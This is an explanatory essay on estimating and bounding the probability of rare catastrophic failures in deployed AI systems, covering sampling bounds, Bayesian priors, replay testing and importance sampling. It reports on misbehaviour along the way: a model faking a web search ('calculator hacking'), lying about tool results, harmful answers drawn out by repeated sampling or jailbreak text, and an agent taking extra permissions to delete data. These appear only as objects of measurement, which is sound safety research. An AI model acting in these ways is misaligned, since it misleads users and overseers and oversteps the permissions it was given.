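# Estimating or Bounding the Risk of Rare Catastrophic Failures in Deployed AI Systems

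## What does it mean to estimate or to bound the risk of a rare AI catastrophe?

A rare catastrophic failure of an AI system is a harmful answer or action that the system produces so rarely that its developers may never see it in testing. Statisticians call such outcomes tail events because they lie at the thin end of a probability distribution, where ordinary samples contain few examples or none. They are a practical problem because language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, handle billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) noted in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

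There are two broad ways to respond to the risk of a rare AI catastrophe. One is to estimate the probability of failure, by sampling and statistical extrapolation, and then decide whether it is acceptable. The other is to limit the harm, or to prove an upper bound on its probability, so that safety does not depend on the estimate. Engineers and financiers argued about this choice long before language models existed.

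Suppose many small firms use the same AI agent to read and pay their invoices, and together their agents make a million payments a day. Almost all the payments are correct, but occasionally one might go to the wrong party.

### How often a rare failure happens

The failure probability, *p*, is the chance that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, produces the specified failure. The failure must be defined precisely enough to have a probability, as in "the money reaches a party other than the one the invoice names" rather than "the agent makes a mistake." The distribution, which statisticians call the reference distribution, must be stated because *p* depends on the mix of uses. For example, *p* will be lower for routine bills from familiar suppliers than for emails from strangers.

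Write *n* for the number of uses. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, a single use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The average number of failures, *np*, is different from the chance of at least one failure. With *p* = 10^-6 (one in a million) and a million payments a day, *np* is 1, so the agent misdirects one payment a day on average. But the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. About 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more.

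*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) covers the same case in a footnote and approximates 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* as *np*, which here equals 1. The approximation is accurate when *np* is well below one, but here it gives a certainty when the actual chance is 63%. The paper's larger point still holds, since the chance of at least one failure over a week is 99.9%. To hold the chance of at least one misdirected payment in a year to 1%, *p* would have to be about 2.8 × 10^-11, or one in 36 billion.

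Real uses vary in risk. If use *i* fails with probability *p_i*, the formula becomes 1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*), or one minus the product of the chances that each use goes well. Jones and colleagues use this version and observe that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest *p_i*.

### Where the rarity lies

A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is rare. For the payment agent, an example would be an invoice with a peculiar layout that leads it to the wrong account number every time. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study this situation using models that always produce the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The same input therefore always gives the same output, and whether a failure occurs depends only on which input arrives. Parulekar and Liu try to estimate probabilities between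 10^-5 and 10^-9.

A failure can also be an unlikely answer to an ordinary input. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent could handle the same plain invoice correctly 99,999 times and wrongly once. The query-level risk of a query is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it is a failure. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without using any tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The requests were chosen for their harmfulness, so these percentages don't estimate failure rates in everyday use, but they show that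 a single refusal is weak evidence that a model would refuse the same request 10,000 times. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that if a probability is small enough, direct sampling will almost certainly return an estimate of zero.

Over a reference distribution, *p* is the average of the query-level risks. Two agents can have the same *p* but need different remedies. One might have a risk of 10^-6 on every invoice, while the other always fails on one invoice in a million and never on the rest. Running each agent twice and comparing the results would catch nearly all of the first agent's errors but none of the second's, because the second agent would make the same errors both times.

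Finally, the invoice and the agent's random choices may both be ordinary while the state of the world is unusual. For example, a payment network may be malfunctioning, or criminals may have broken into a supplier's email. Such conditions affect many uses at once. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who works on engineering risk at Stanford, discusses the same problem in physical systems in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025). An earthquake shakes every part of a building together, and she explains that unless the analyst accounts for this dependence explicitly, the risk estimate may be far too low.

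Dependence between failures can concentrate them on a few days without changing the average rate. Suppose the agent never fails on 999 days in 1,000, but on the remaining day, when the network is down, it fails once in every 1,000 payments. Averaged over all days, *p* is still 10^-6 and there is still one failure a day. But the chance of any failure on a given day drops from 63% to 0.1%, and about 1,000 failures occur on a bad day. A year-long trial would have roughly a 69% chance of seeing no failures.

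### Probability, exposure and severity

So far a failure has counted as one failure, whatever it costs. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets": what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Bank regulation splits the consequences once more. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a document from the body that sets international standards for banks, gives the expected loss on a loan as a product:

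expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default.

Exposure at default is the amount outstanding when the borrower stops paying. Loss given default is the fraction of that amount that the bank never gets back.

The same split works for AI. Exposure is the amount that can be lost if the failure happens, measured in money or as the number of people, systems or actions the failure could affect. Severity is the share of that exposure the failure destroys.

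A payment failure shows why it helps to separate the probability of a failure from its severity. The OECD incident database entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous trading bot built by an OpenAI employee, with its own cryptocurrency wallet. When a stranger on social media asked for a small donation, the bot sent its entire token holdings, worth about $441,000. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so the whole amount was lost. Nobody knows the probability *p* of that failure, but its severity depended on what the wallet held, and a wallet holding $500 could have lost only $500.

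Multiplying the three factors gives an average loss, which can mislead by hiding how large the worst losses are. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $441,000 and a 0.44% chance of losing $100 both have an expected loss of 44 cents per use, but a small firm could easily absorb the $100 loss and might not survive the $441,000 one. Paté-Cornell calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk because a cautious decision maker gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and hold capital against rare, larger losses. They decide how much capital to hold using value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability.

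### Estimates, bounds and limits

People often talk about "bounding" a risk when they mean quite different things. Four need separating, and the payment agent can illustrate them all.

Suppose testers run ten million realistic payments and four are misdirected. The point estimate of *p*, the best single guess, is four divided by ten million, or 4 × 10^-7. The true value may be higher or lower. Developers already make such estimates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model to predict how often it would misbehave after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

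An upper confidence bound, computed from the same data, is the largest value of *p* at which a result this good would not be surprising. With four failures in ten million, the 95% bound is about 9.2 × 10^-7, more than twice the point estimate. The 95% describes the procedure. If testers used it on many different systems, the bound would fall below the true probability at most one time in twenty. With no failures in ten million payments, the point estimate is zero, which nobody should believe, while the bound is about 3 × 10^-7, by the rule of three. The estimate and the bound apply only to the distribution the testers sampled from.

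A bound can be proved without a sample of failures. Suppose the bank sends the true payee a random six-digit code, releases the money only to someone who enters it, and accepts one attempt. A wrong party doesn't have the code and must guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The probability that money reaches a wrong party is therefore the probability that the agent picks one, multiplied by 10^-6, so it cannot exceed 10^-6 even if the agent picks a wrong party every time. This bound applies only if the assumptions hold. If a fraudster can persuade the true payee to read out the code over the phone, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the system, and the probability of a wrong payment can exceed 10^-6.

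An exposure limit caps the loss from each failure without changing the probability of failure, *p*. For example, each firm might give the agent a prepaid account with $500 in it and top it up by hand. If the agent empties the account once, the firm loses $500 whether *p* is 10^-9 or 1, so bounding that loss doesn't require an estimate of *p*. The limit doesn't stop the failure from happening to many firms on the same day, and it can fail if the agent finds a way to top up the account itself.

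### Why average performance does not settle the matter

A system can perform well on average and still have almost any distribution of rare, severe failures. An agent that pays 99.99% of invoices correctly and one that pays 99.9999% correctly differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small for most benchmarks to detect. But at a million payments a day, the first misdirects 100 payments and the second misdirects one. Average accuracy also gives a misdirected $20 payment the same weight as an emptied account.

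Training can also miss rare failures, because developers train models to do well on average, and an input that turns up once in a million examples has little influence on the result. Parulekar and Liu make this point, as does *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. A footnote in the essay adds that a system usually spends far longer in use than in training, so a constant chance of catastrophe could be too low to show up during training but still high enough to make a catastrophe likely eventually.

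More realistic testing helps, but only with failures above a certain frequency. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For the payment agent, a failure at that rate would happen five times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million uses has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million.

### The case for numbers and the case for limits

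Those who favour estimation argue that people need it to choose between safety measures. A firm with money for either a second human reviewer or a better fraud filter needs to know which removes more risk, and it cannot tell from ratings such as "low" and "moderate". Paté-Cornell argues that qualitative ratings do not allow rational comparison and do not deal systematically with failures that depend on one another. In her view, an analyst can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by combining the probabilities of the steps leading to it, using test data, similar systems and expert judgement. She also thinks that leaving a rare but grave scenario out of the analysis is itself a decision, and that people should at least make it openly.

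The Alignment Research Center also argues that we might be able to estimate the risk of catastrophe from a model's internal structure. Nobody can search every possible input, so failing to find one that causes a catastrophe proves little. But if a catastrophe requires twenty internal features to be active together, and each is active one time in a hundred, the estimated probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, even if nobody has found an input that activates all twenty. This holds only if the features are independent, which is a strong assumption. The group also thinks rough estimates would be enough for its main purpose, because catastrophic actions are complicated, and a model that sometimes chooses them deliberately should produce them far more often than one that could only produce them by chance.

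*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), an essay about the 2008 financial crisis by the former derivatives trader Nassim Taleb, is the best-known statement of the opposing case. Taleb estimates that it takes some 3,000 days of data to determine the frequency of an event that happens every 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens every 5,000 days. Estimates for events beyond the range of the data have to rely on theory, and many distributions fit the same observations but give different probabilities for those events. If the rarest events also do the most damage, we know least about the events that matter most. Taleb advises changing the exposure to such events, which he calls "clipping tails" and which can be justified without evidence that the danger is present.

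In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about forecasts of human extinction from AI. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. They object to guesswork about an event with no precedent, but accept estimates of asteroid risk, where physics and thousands of small impacts support the extrapolation. The risk of misdirected payments is more like asteroid risk, since testers can run the agent and count how often they occur. But a very small probability is hard to check after the fact, whether it is for extinction or for a misdirected payment.

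A cap on losses still holds when the estimate of *p* is wrong. If the true *p* is a hundred times the estimate, the payment agent misdirects a hundred payments a day instead of one, and any one of them could empty the main account of a firm that gave the agent access to it. If the agent can draw only on an account holding $500, the firm loses at most $500. An estimator would reply that this firm cannot pay a $3,000 rent bill through the agent, and that choosing between a $500 account and a $5,000 one means weighing convenience against the chance of loss, which depends on *p*. Some harms also cannot be capped this way, such as what a person does with working instructions for a weapon once a model has provided them.

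## What can tests without a failure show?

Suppose testers run the payment agent *n* times and every payment reaches the right party. The failure probability, *p*, might be zero, or more runs might have produced a failure. These results can only rule out values of *p* so high that at least one of the *n* runs would probably have failed.

### The rule of three

If the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

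(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations to check its method of predicting misbehaviour. If a sample of that size contained no failures of a given kind, *p* could still be as high as 2.3 × 10^-6, or about 2,300 failures per billion uses. The payment agent handles almost that many payments in a day, so the same bound would allow about two misdirected payments a day.

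A test without a failure can be too small to compare two models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) describe a small open model that they trained further to write a program that securely compares two secret codes. In a typical set of 2,000 runs, neither the original model nor the retrained one failed. By the rule of three, either could still have been failing up to 0.15% of the time, so the test couldn't show whether the extra training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to tell the two models apart.

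When there are some failures, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. For *x* failures in *n* tests, its upper bound is the largest *p* at which a result of *x* or fewer failures would still have at least a 5% chance. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a paper on passing questions from weaker language models to stronger ones, gives the formula:

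upper bound = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*).

Here δ is the permitted error rate, 0.05 for 95% confidence, and Beta⁻¹ is the quantile function of the beta distribution, which most statistical software can compute. With no failures the formula reduces to 1 − δ^(1/*n*), the exact version of the rule of three. In a large sample, one failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and ten failures raise it to about 17/*n*.

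When a test run produces no harmful samples, the lower end of the interval is zero, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the method's shortcomings. We can't tell from such a run whether a failure never happens or happens once in ten million uses.

Measuring the failure probability *p* takes many more tests than putting an upper bound on it. A direct estimate from *n* tests has a typical relative error of about 1/√(*np*), so getting within 10% takes around 100 failures. If *p* is one in a million, that means around 100 million tests. Importance sampling can reduce this number by making failures more common in the tests and then correcting the estimate for the change.

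### What counts as a test

The *n* in 3/*n* is the number of independent tests drawn from the reference distribution. Running the same invoice 10,000 times measures only that invoice's query-level risk.

Failures that share a cause are harder to spot. After a year of 365 million payments without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound on *p* of 8.2 × 10^-9. But if the agent fails only on the rare days when the payment network is down, as in the earlier example, the true *p* is 10^-6, about 120 times the bound, and a year without a failure is more likely than not. For failures like this, the testers have effectively run 365 tests, one a day, and can conclude only that bad days make up less than about 0.8% of all days.

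For the 3/*n* bound to hold, the testers must also recognise every failure that occurs. If their checker catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The 95% confidence applies to a test that the testers planned in advance and ran once, so retesting after a failure undermines it. Suppose the testers find a failure, patch the agent, start again, and repeat this until a run of *n* trials has no failures. If the patches do nothing and *p* stays at 3/*n*, each run has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and ten runs have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

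### The chance that the next uses are clean

A firm deciding whether to use the agent may care less about a ceiling on *p* than about the chance of getting through the next month without a failure. Bayesian statistics can supply that number, but it needs a prior, which is a distribution describing what someone believed about *p* before the tests. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean uses, the chance that the next *m* are clean too is

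∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. When *m* equals *n*, the answer is about one half. A million clean payments therefore justify an even bet on the next million, and odds of about one in eleven on the next ten million. This is one argument for releasing a system in stages, with each stage not much larger than the clean record behind it.

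The uniform prior is pessimistic, since it gives a 50% chance that the agent fails more often than it succeeds. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1. After *n* clean uses, it gives about a 71% chance that the next *n* are also clean, compared with about 50% for the uniform prior. The gap is proportionally larger for longer predictions. After 1.3 million clean uses, the chance of a clean billion is 0.13% with the uniform prior and 3.6% with the Jeffreys prior. The choice of prior matters less for more modest questions, such as how often a behaviour occurs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior to turn counts into rates for OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. That prior in effect adds half a failure to each count. The uniform prior would have added a whole one, doubling the estimate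 for any behaviour that never appeared.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, lets an assessor avoid choosing a full prior. The assessor commits to a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that *p* is at most 10^-7," and then takes the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with that statement would give.

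Suppose the assessor wants to claim that *p* is at most 10^-6, after a million clean payments. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the belief exactly at 10^-7 and the other 10% just above 10^-6, where the claim is false but the failures are hardest to catch. An agent at 10^-7 has a 90% chance of a clean million, and one at 10^-6 has a 37% chance. The assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

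(0.9 × 0.90) ÷ (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96%.

An assessor who started out only 50% sure would be 71% sure after seeing the same evidence. So the prior still matters a great deal, but it is now stated in one sentence that other people can dispute.

Some assessors may also think it possible that a program has no faults at all. If they give that a 50% chance, the probability that the program never fails in future stays at or above 50%, no matter how many times it is used. This might be reasonable for a short program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to defend for a language model that picks its words at random and gives almost every possible next word some probability.

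### The ultrahigh-reliability arguments

Engineers ran into these limits when they began using software to control aircraft. The usual target for catastrophic failures in a civil airliner is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test to show that this target is met would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

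Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), then considered ways around it. One was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Measuring how often they fail together takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

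Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the Bayesian version of the argument the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who concludes from such a test that the system will fail only once in a billion hours must have believed something close to that already. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They thought combining this evidence with testing would support stronger claims, but that these would still be much weaker than needed.

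The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

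Language models are much easier to test than cars, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once, but they also get much more use. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in the next *m* uses is below 1%, testers need to show that *p*, the chance of failure per use, is below 0.01/*m*, which takes about 300*m* clean tests. For an agent that makes payments, covering a year of use would take 300 years' worth of test payments. The agent would have changed long before testers finished, and a clean record for one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

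These arguments concern what testing could have shown about a system before it was used. They don't show that the systems are unsafe, and airliners with software controls have flown safely for decades.

### Replaying real conversations

A bound is only useful if the tests resemble real use, so OpenAI's replay method, Deployment Simulation, builds its tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from an existing model's recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the misbehaviour rates with those from the simulation. Using real conversations also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

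The study covered four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All 1.3 million conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, the developer interface and conversations with file attachments. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, which ranged from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. They filed the first predictions before the model's release in March. They replaced them in April, after the release, when they had improved the simulation but had not yet looked at the outcomes.

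The median error was a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. GPT-5.4's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI expects to reduce. Without those differences, GPT-5.4's largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

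The method's advantage over simpler predictions depends on how much the model has changed. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. But they came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least half, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the rate of hateful content rose from 11 to 38 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation correctly predicted a rise.

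All these behaviours were common enough to count. OpenAI gives the method's lower limit as one in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurred at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no examples more than a third of the time.

Tests without a failure give a weaker bound on misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. The audit found no new types in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. On those assumptions, they could rule out new types more common than about one in 35,000 replies. For a single type that the audit never missed, the rule of three would have given a bound of one in 230,000. There is also little evidence that the audit works. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of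 GPT-5.1, but that was one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran this check afterwards.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. Testing the payment agent on last month's invoices requires a simulated bank, because a real one would send the money. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, using a second model to simulate the tools. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, another model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones. This is encouraging for typical behaviour, but a simulated bank will reproduce a rare network fault only if its designers or its data include one.

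### Certificates for a stated distribution

Another line of work specifies the reference distribution exactly, then uses Clopper-Pearson to bound the failure probability over it. These papers call the bound a certificate. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to social bias. It takes a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, adds the same randomly generated opening to each, and checks whether the model's answers treat the groups differently. Repeating this with new random openings gives a confidence interval for the probability that a set of answers is unbiased. The method requires independent samples, and *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions and automatically drawing independent samples from them.

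Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend the method to conversations. They took 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, and wrote 100 related but milder questions for each. They defined four ways of randomly drawing a five-question conversation. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds text meant to bypass the model's safety training. Another moves towards the harmful goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. They sampled 50 conversations for each combination of goal and sampling method, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply disclosed the harmful information.

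The certificates were good at showing that models were unsafe, but much less informative about the safest models. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the median interval under one distribution ran from 72% to 94%, so even its lower end was alarming. The best median result, for Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime, ran from 0% to 7.1%, which is exactly the interval that 50 conversations without a failure give. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 6%, but a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If there were ten billion equally likely conversations, an upper bound of 7.1% would still allow 710 million harmful ones. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure for every goal and every distribution.

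The 95% confidence level also applies to each certificate separately. Six models, 68 goals and four distributions make 1,632 intervals, and if each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, an average of up to about 80 could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the ceiling after 50 clean conversations would have to rise from 7.1% to about 20%. The published medians hide variation between goals, since a model can have a median of zero failures and still fail often on a few goals.

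The confidence level covers only random sampling error, not mistakes by the judge, so a certificate based on GPT-4o's verdicts bounds how often GPT-4o would call a conversation harmful. Chaudhary and colleagues likewise leave the choice of bias detector to the user. They describe their certificates as statements about average behaviour, because they don't draw the openings from a distribution of proven worst cases. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can use it every time, however rare it was in the sample.

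A certificate also does not carry over to a different distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of generating random prompts, using the same 100 random starting points for both. With one, at least half of Nemotron-9B's replies reached the 20,003-token limit. With the other, about 95% stopped within 843 tokens. A certificate for overlong replies could therefore have shown a very high failure rate or a very low one, depending on how the prompts were generated, and been correct either way. Eshra and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt distribution changes the quantity being measured, and that their own figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

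## Can rare failures be made frequent enough to count?

Testers can alter a model so that it fails often, count the failures, and calculate from them how often the unaltered model fails. The standard method is importance sampling.

### How reweighting works

Take one plain invoice, and let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the payment agent gives the answer *x*. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The query-level risk is the total probability of the failing answers:

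risk = Σ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*).

Now suppose an altered copy of the agent gives the answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

risk = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

This is an average over the copy's answers, so testers can estimate it by sampling *n* answers from the copy, adding up the weights *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of the failures, and dividing by *n*. If the copy can produce every failure the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true risk. Anyone who can see both models' token probabilities can easily compute the weights, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

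Suppose the agent's only error is to swap two digits of the account number, with probability 2 × 10^-5, and the copy does this 20% of the time. Each swap then has a weight of 2 × 10^-5 ÷ 0.2, or 10^-4. About 200 of 1,000 samples from the copy contain a swap, so the estimate is 200 × 10^-4 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^-5, with a typical error of about 6%. Direct sampling would need 12.5 million samples to get the same typical error.

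The weights of real answers vary and can be extreme. If the copy gave each token in a 200-token answer a probability 5% lower than the original did, that answer's weight would be about 28,500.

### When the copy misses a way of failing

Suppose the agent makes another error. With probability 8 × 10^-5, it pays an account number it finds in an email footer, so the total risk is 10^-4. The change that made swapped digits common in the copy also made this error rarer, and the copy makes it only once in 100,000 answers.

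A run of 1,000 samples from the copy has a 99% chance of containing no footer errors. In that case, the testers see about 200 swapped digits, all with the same weight, and report a risk of 2 × 10^-5, with a 95% interval from about 1.75 × 10^-5 to 2.25 × 10^-5. The true risk is five times as high, but the testers cannot tell that from the sample.

The estimate is still unbiased, because occasional overestimates balance the usual underestimates. In the 1% of runs where a footer error appears, that error has a weight of 8, and the estimate is about 80 times the true risk.

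This makes importance sampling better at showing that a risk is high than at showing that it is low. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on the risk with 95% confidence, even if the copy misses some failures, but no similar rule gives an upper bound. As a precaution, testers could draw 500 of their 1,000 samples from the original model. If none of those showed a failure, the rule of three would only let testers rule out missed failures more common than about 0.6%.

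Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples testers need. Let *D* be the average of ln[*P*(*x* | failure) ÷ *Q*(*x*)] over the original model's failures, where *P*(*x* | failure) is the share of those failures that take the form *x*. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the logarithms cluster near their average, testers need about e^*D* samples, and with far fewer their estimate will probably be too low. They need about 150 samples when *D* is 5 and about 160,000 when *D* is 12.

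Nobody can calculate *D* without a good sample of the original's failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis also caution against using the variation within a sample to judge whether it is large enough. In the example above, that variation would give an estimated error of 6%. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), importance sampling can "fail dramatically, even compared to crude Monte Carlo" (direct sampling) when a rare event has two or more most likely forms.

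### A less safe copy of a language model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They made their copies by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs and needs no retraining. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction closely tied to refusing, and removing part of it from the activations at every layer makes the copy refuse less often.

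Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also makes the copy differ more from the original and the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues used two techniques to limit this difference. The first blends the copy's token probabilities with the original's at every step, which ensures that the copy can produce anything the original can. In the second, the steered copy writes only the first few tokens of an answer and the original writes the rest. Because the later tokens come from the original, their probabilities are unchanged, and only the first few tokens affect the weight.

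To choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, the researchers generated answers to 10% of the requests using random settings. They kept the combination that gave the most probability to the failures they found, counting each failure according to its weight. They then used one copy with those settings to estimate the risk of every request.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around 10^-4, whereas 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of including no failures.

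However, the direct counts are a weak check at that level, because one failure in 10,000 samples is consistent with a risk anywhere from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of the method's accuracy below 10^-4.

Repeated sampling can also change how models compare. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged by their single most likely answer to each request. But after 10,000 samples per request, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

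### The same request in different words

Angell and colleagues then had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites kept the meaning and used no tricks to get around safety training, but they often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk was 1.3 × 10^-7 with the original wording and 0.28 with the riskiest rewrite. Even if the other 24 rewrites had no risk, the average over all 25 would be about 0.011, or about 86,000 times the original estimate.

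The very low estimates are hard to trust, because an estimate would also be very low if it missed a way the model can fail. But direct sampling supports the high ones. When Llama answered each of 100 requests 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11 of them in their original wording and to 61 in the wording with the highest estimated risk.

The risk in use depends on how people phrase their requests, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to it. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the risk of unseen queries, which is a task for extreme value theory.

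### Training the copy to fail

Steering towards a failure requires examples of it. If the failure happens once in ten million answers, finding those examples is the same problem as before. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the copy without any examples of the failure.

They started from a formula for the error of importance sampling. If *r* is the copy's failure rate, then

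(relative error)² = (1 − *r* + χ²) ÷ (*n* × *r*).

Here χ² measures how unevenly the copy amplifies different failures, and is zero if the copy makes them all more likely by the same factor. When the payment agent's only error is swapping digits, *r* is 0.2 and χ² is zero, which gives the earlier 6% error. Adding the footer error raises χ² to about 12,800 and the true error to about 800%, though the error estimated from most samples would still be 6%.

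Good training should therefore raise *r* and keep χ² low. The event is too rare to guide the training, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a score that varies smoothly and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, they suggest scoring how likely the agent is to issue the delete command. The score can include harmless cases, since the final count discards them, but it should cover every important way of failing, because training would steer the copy away from any that were left out.

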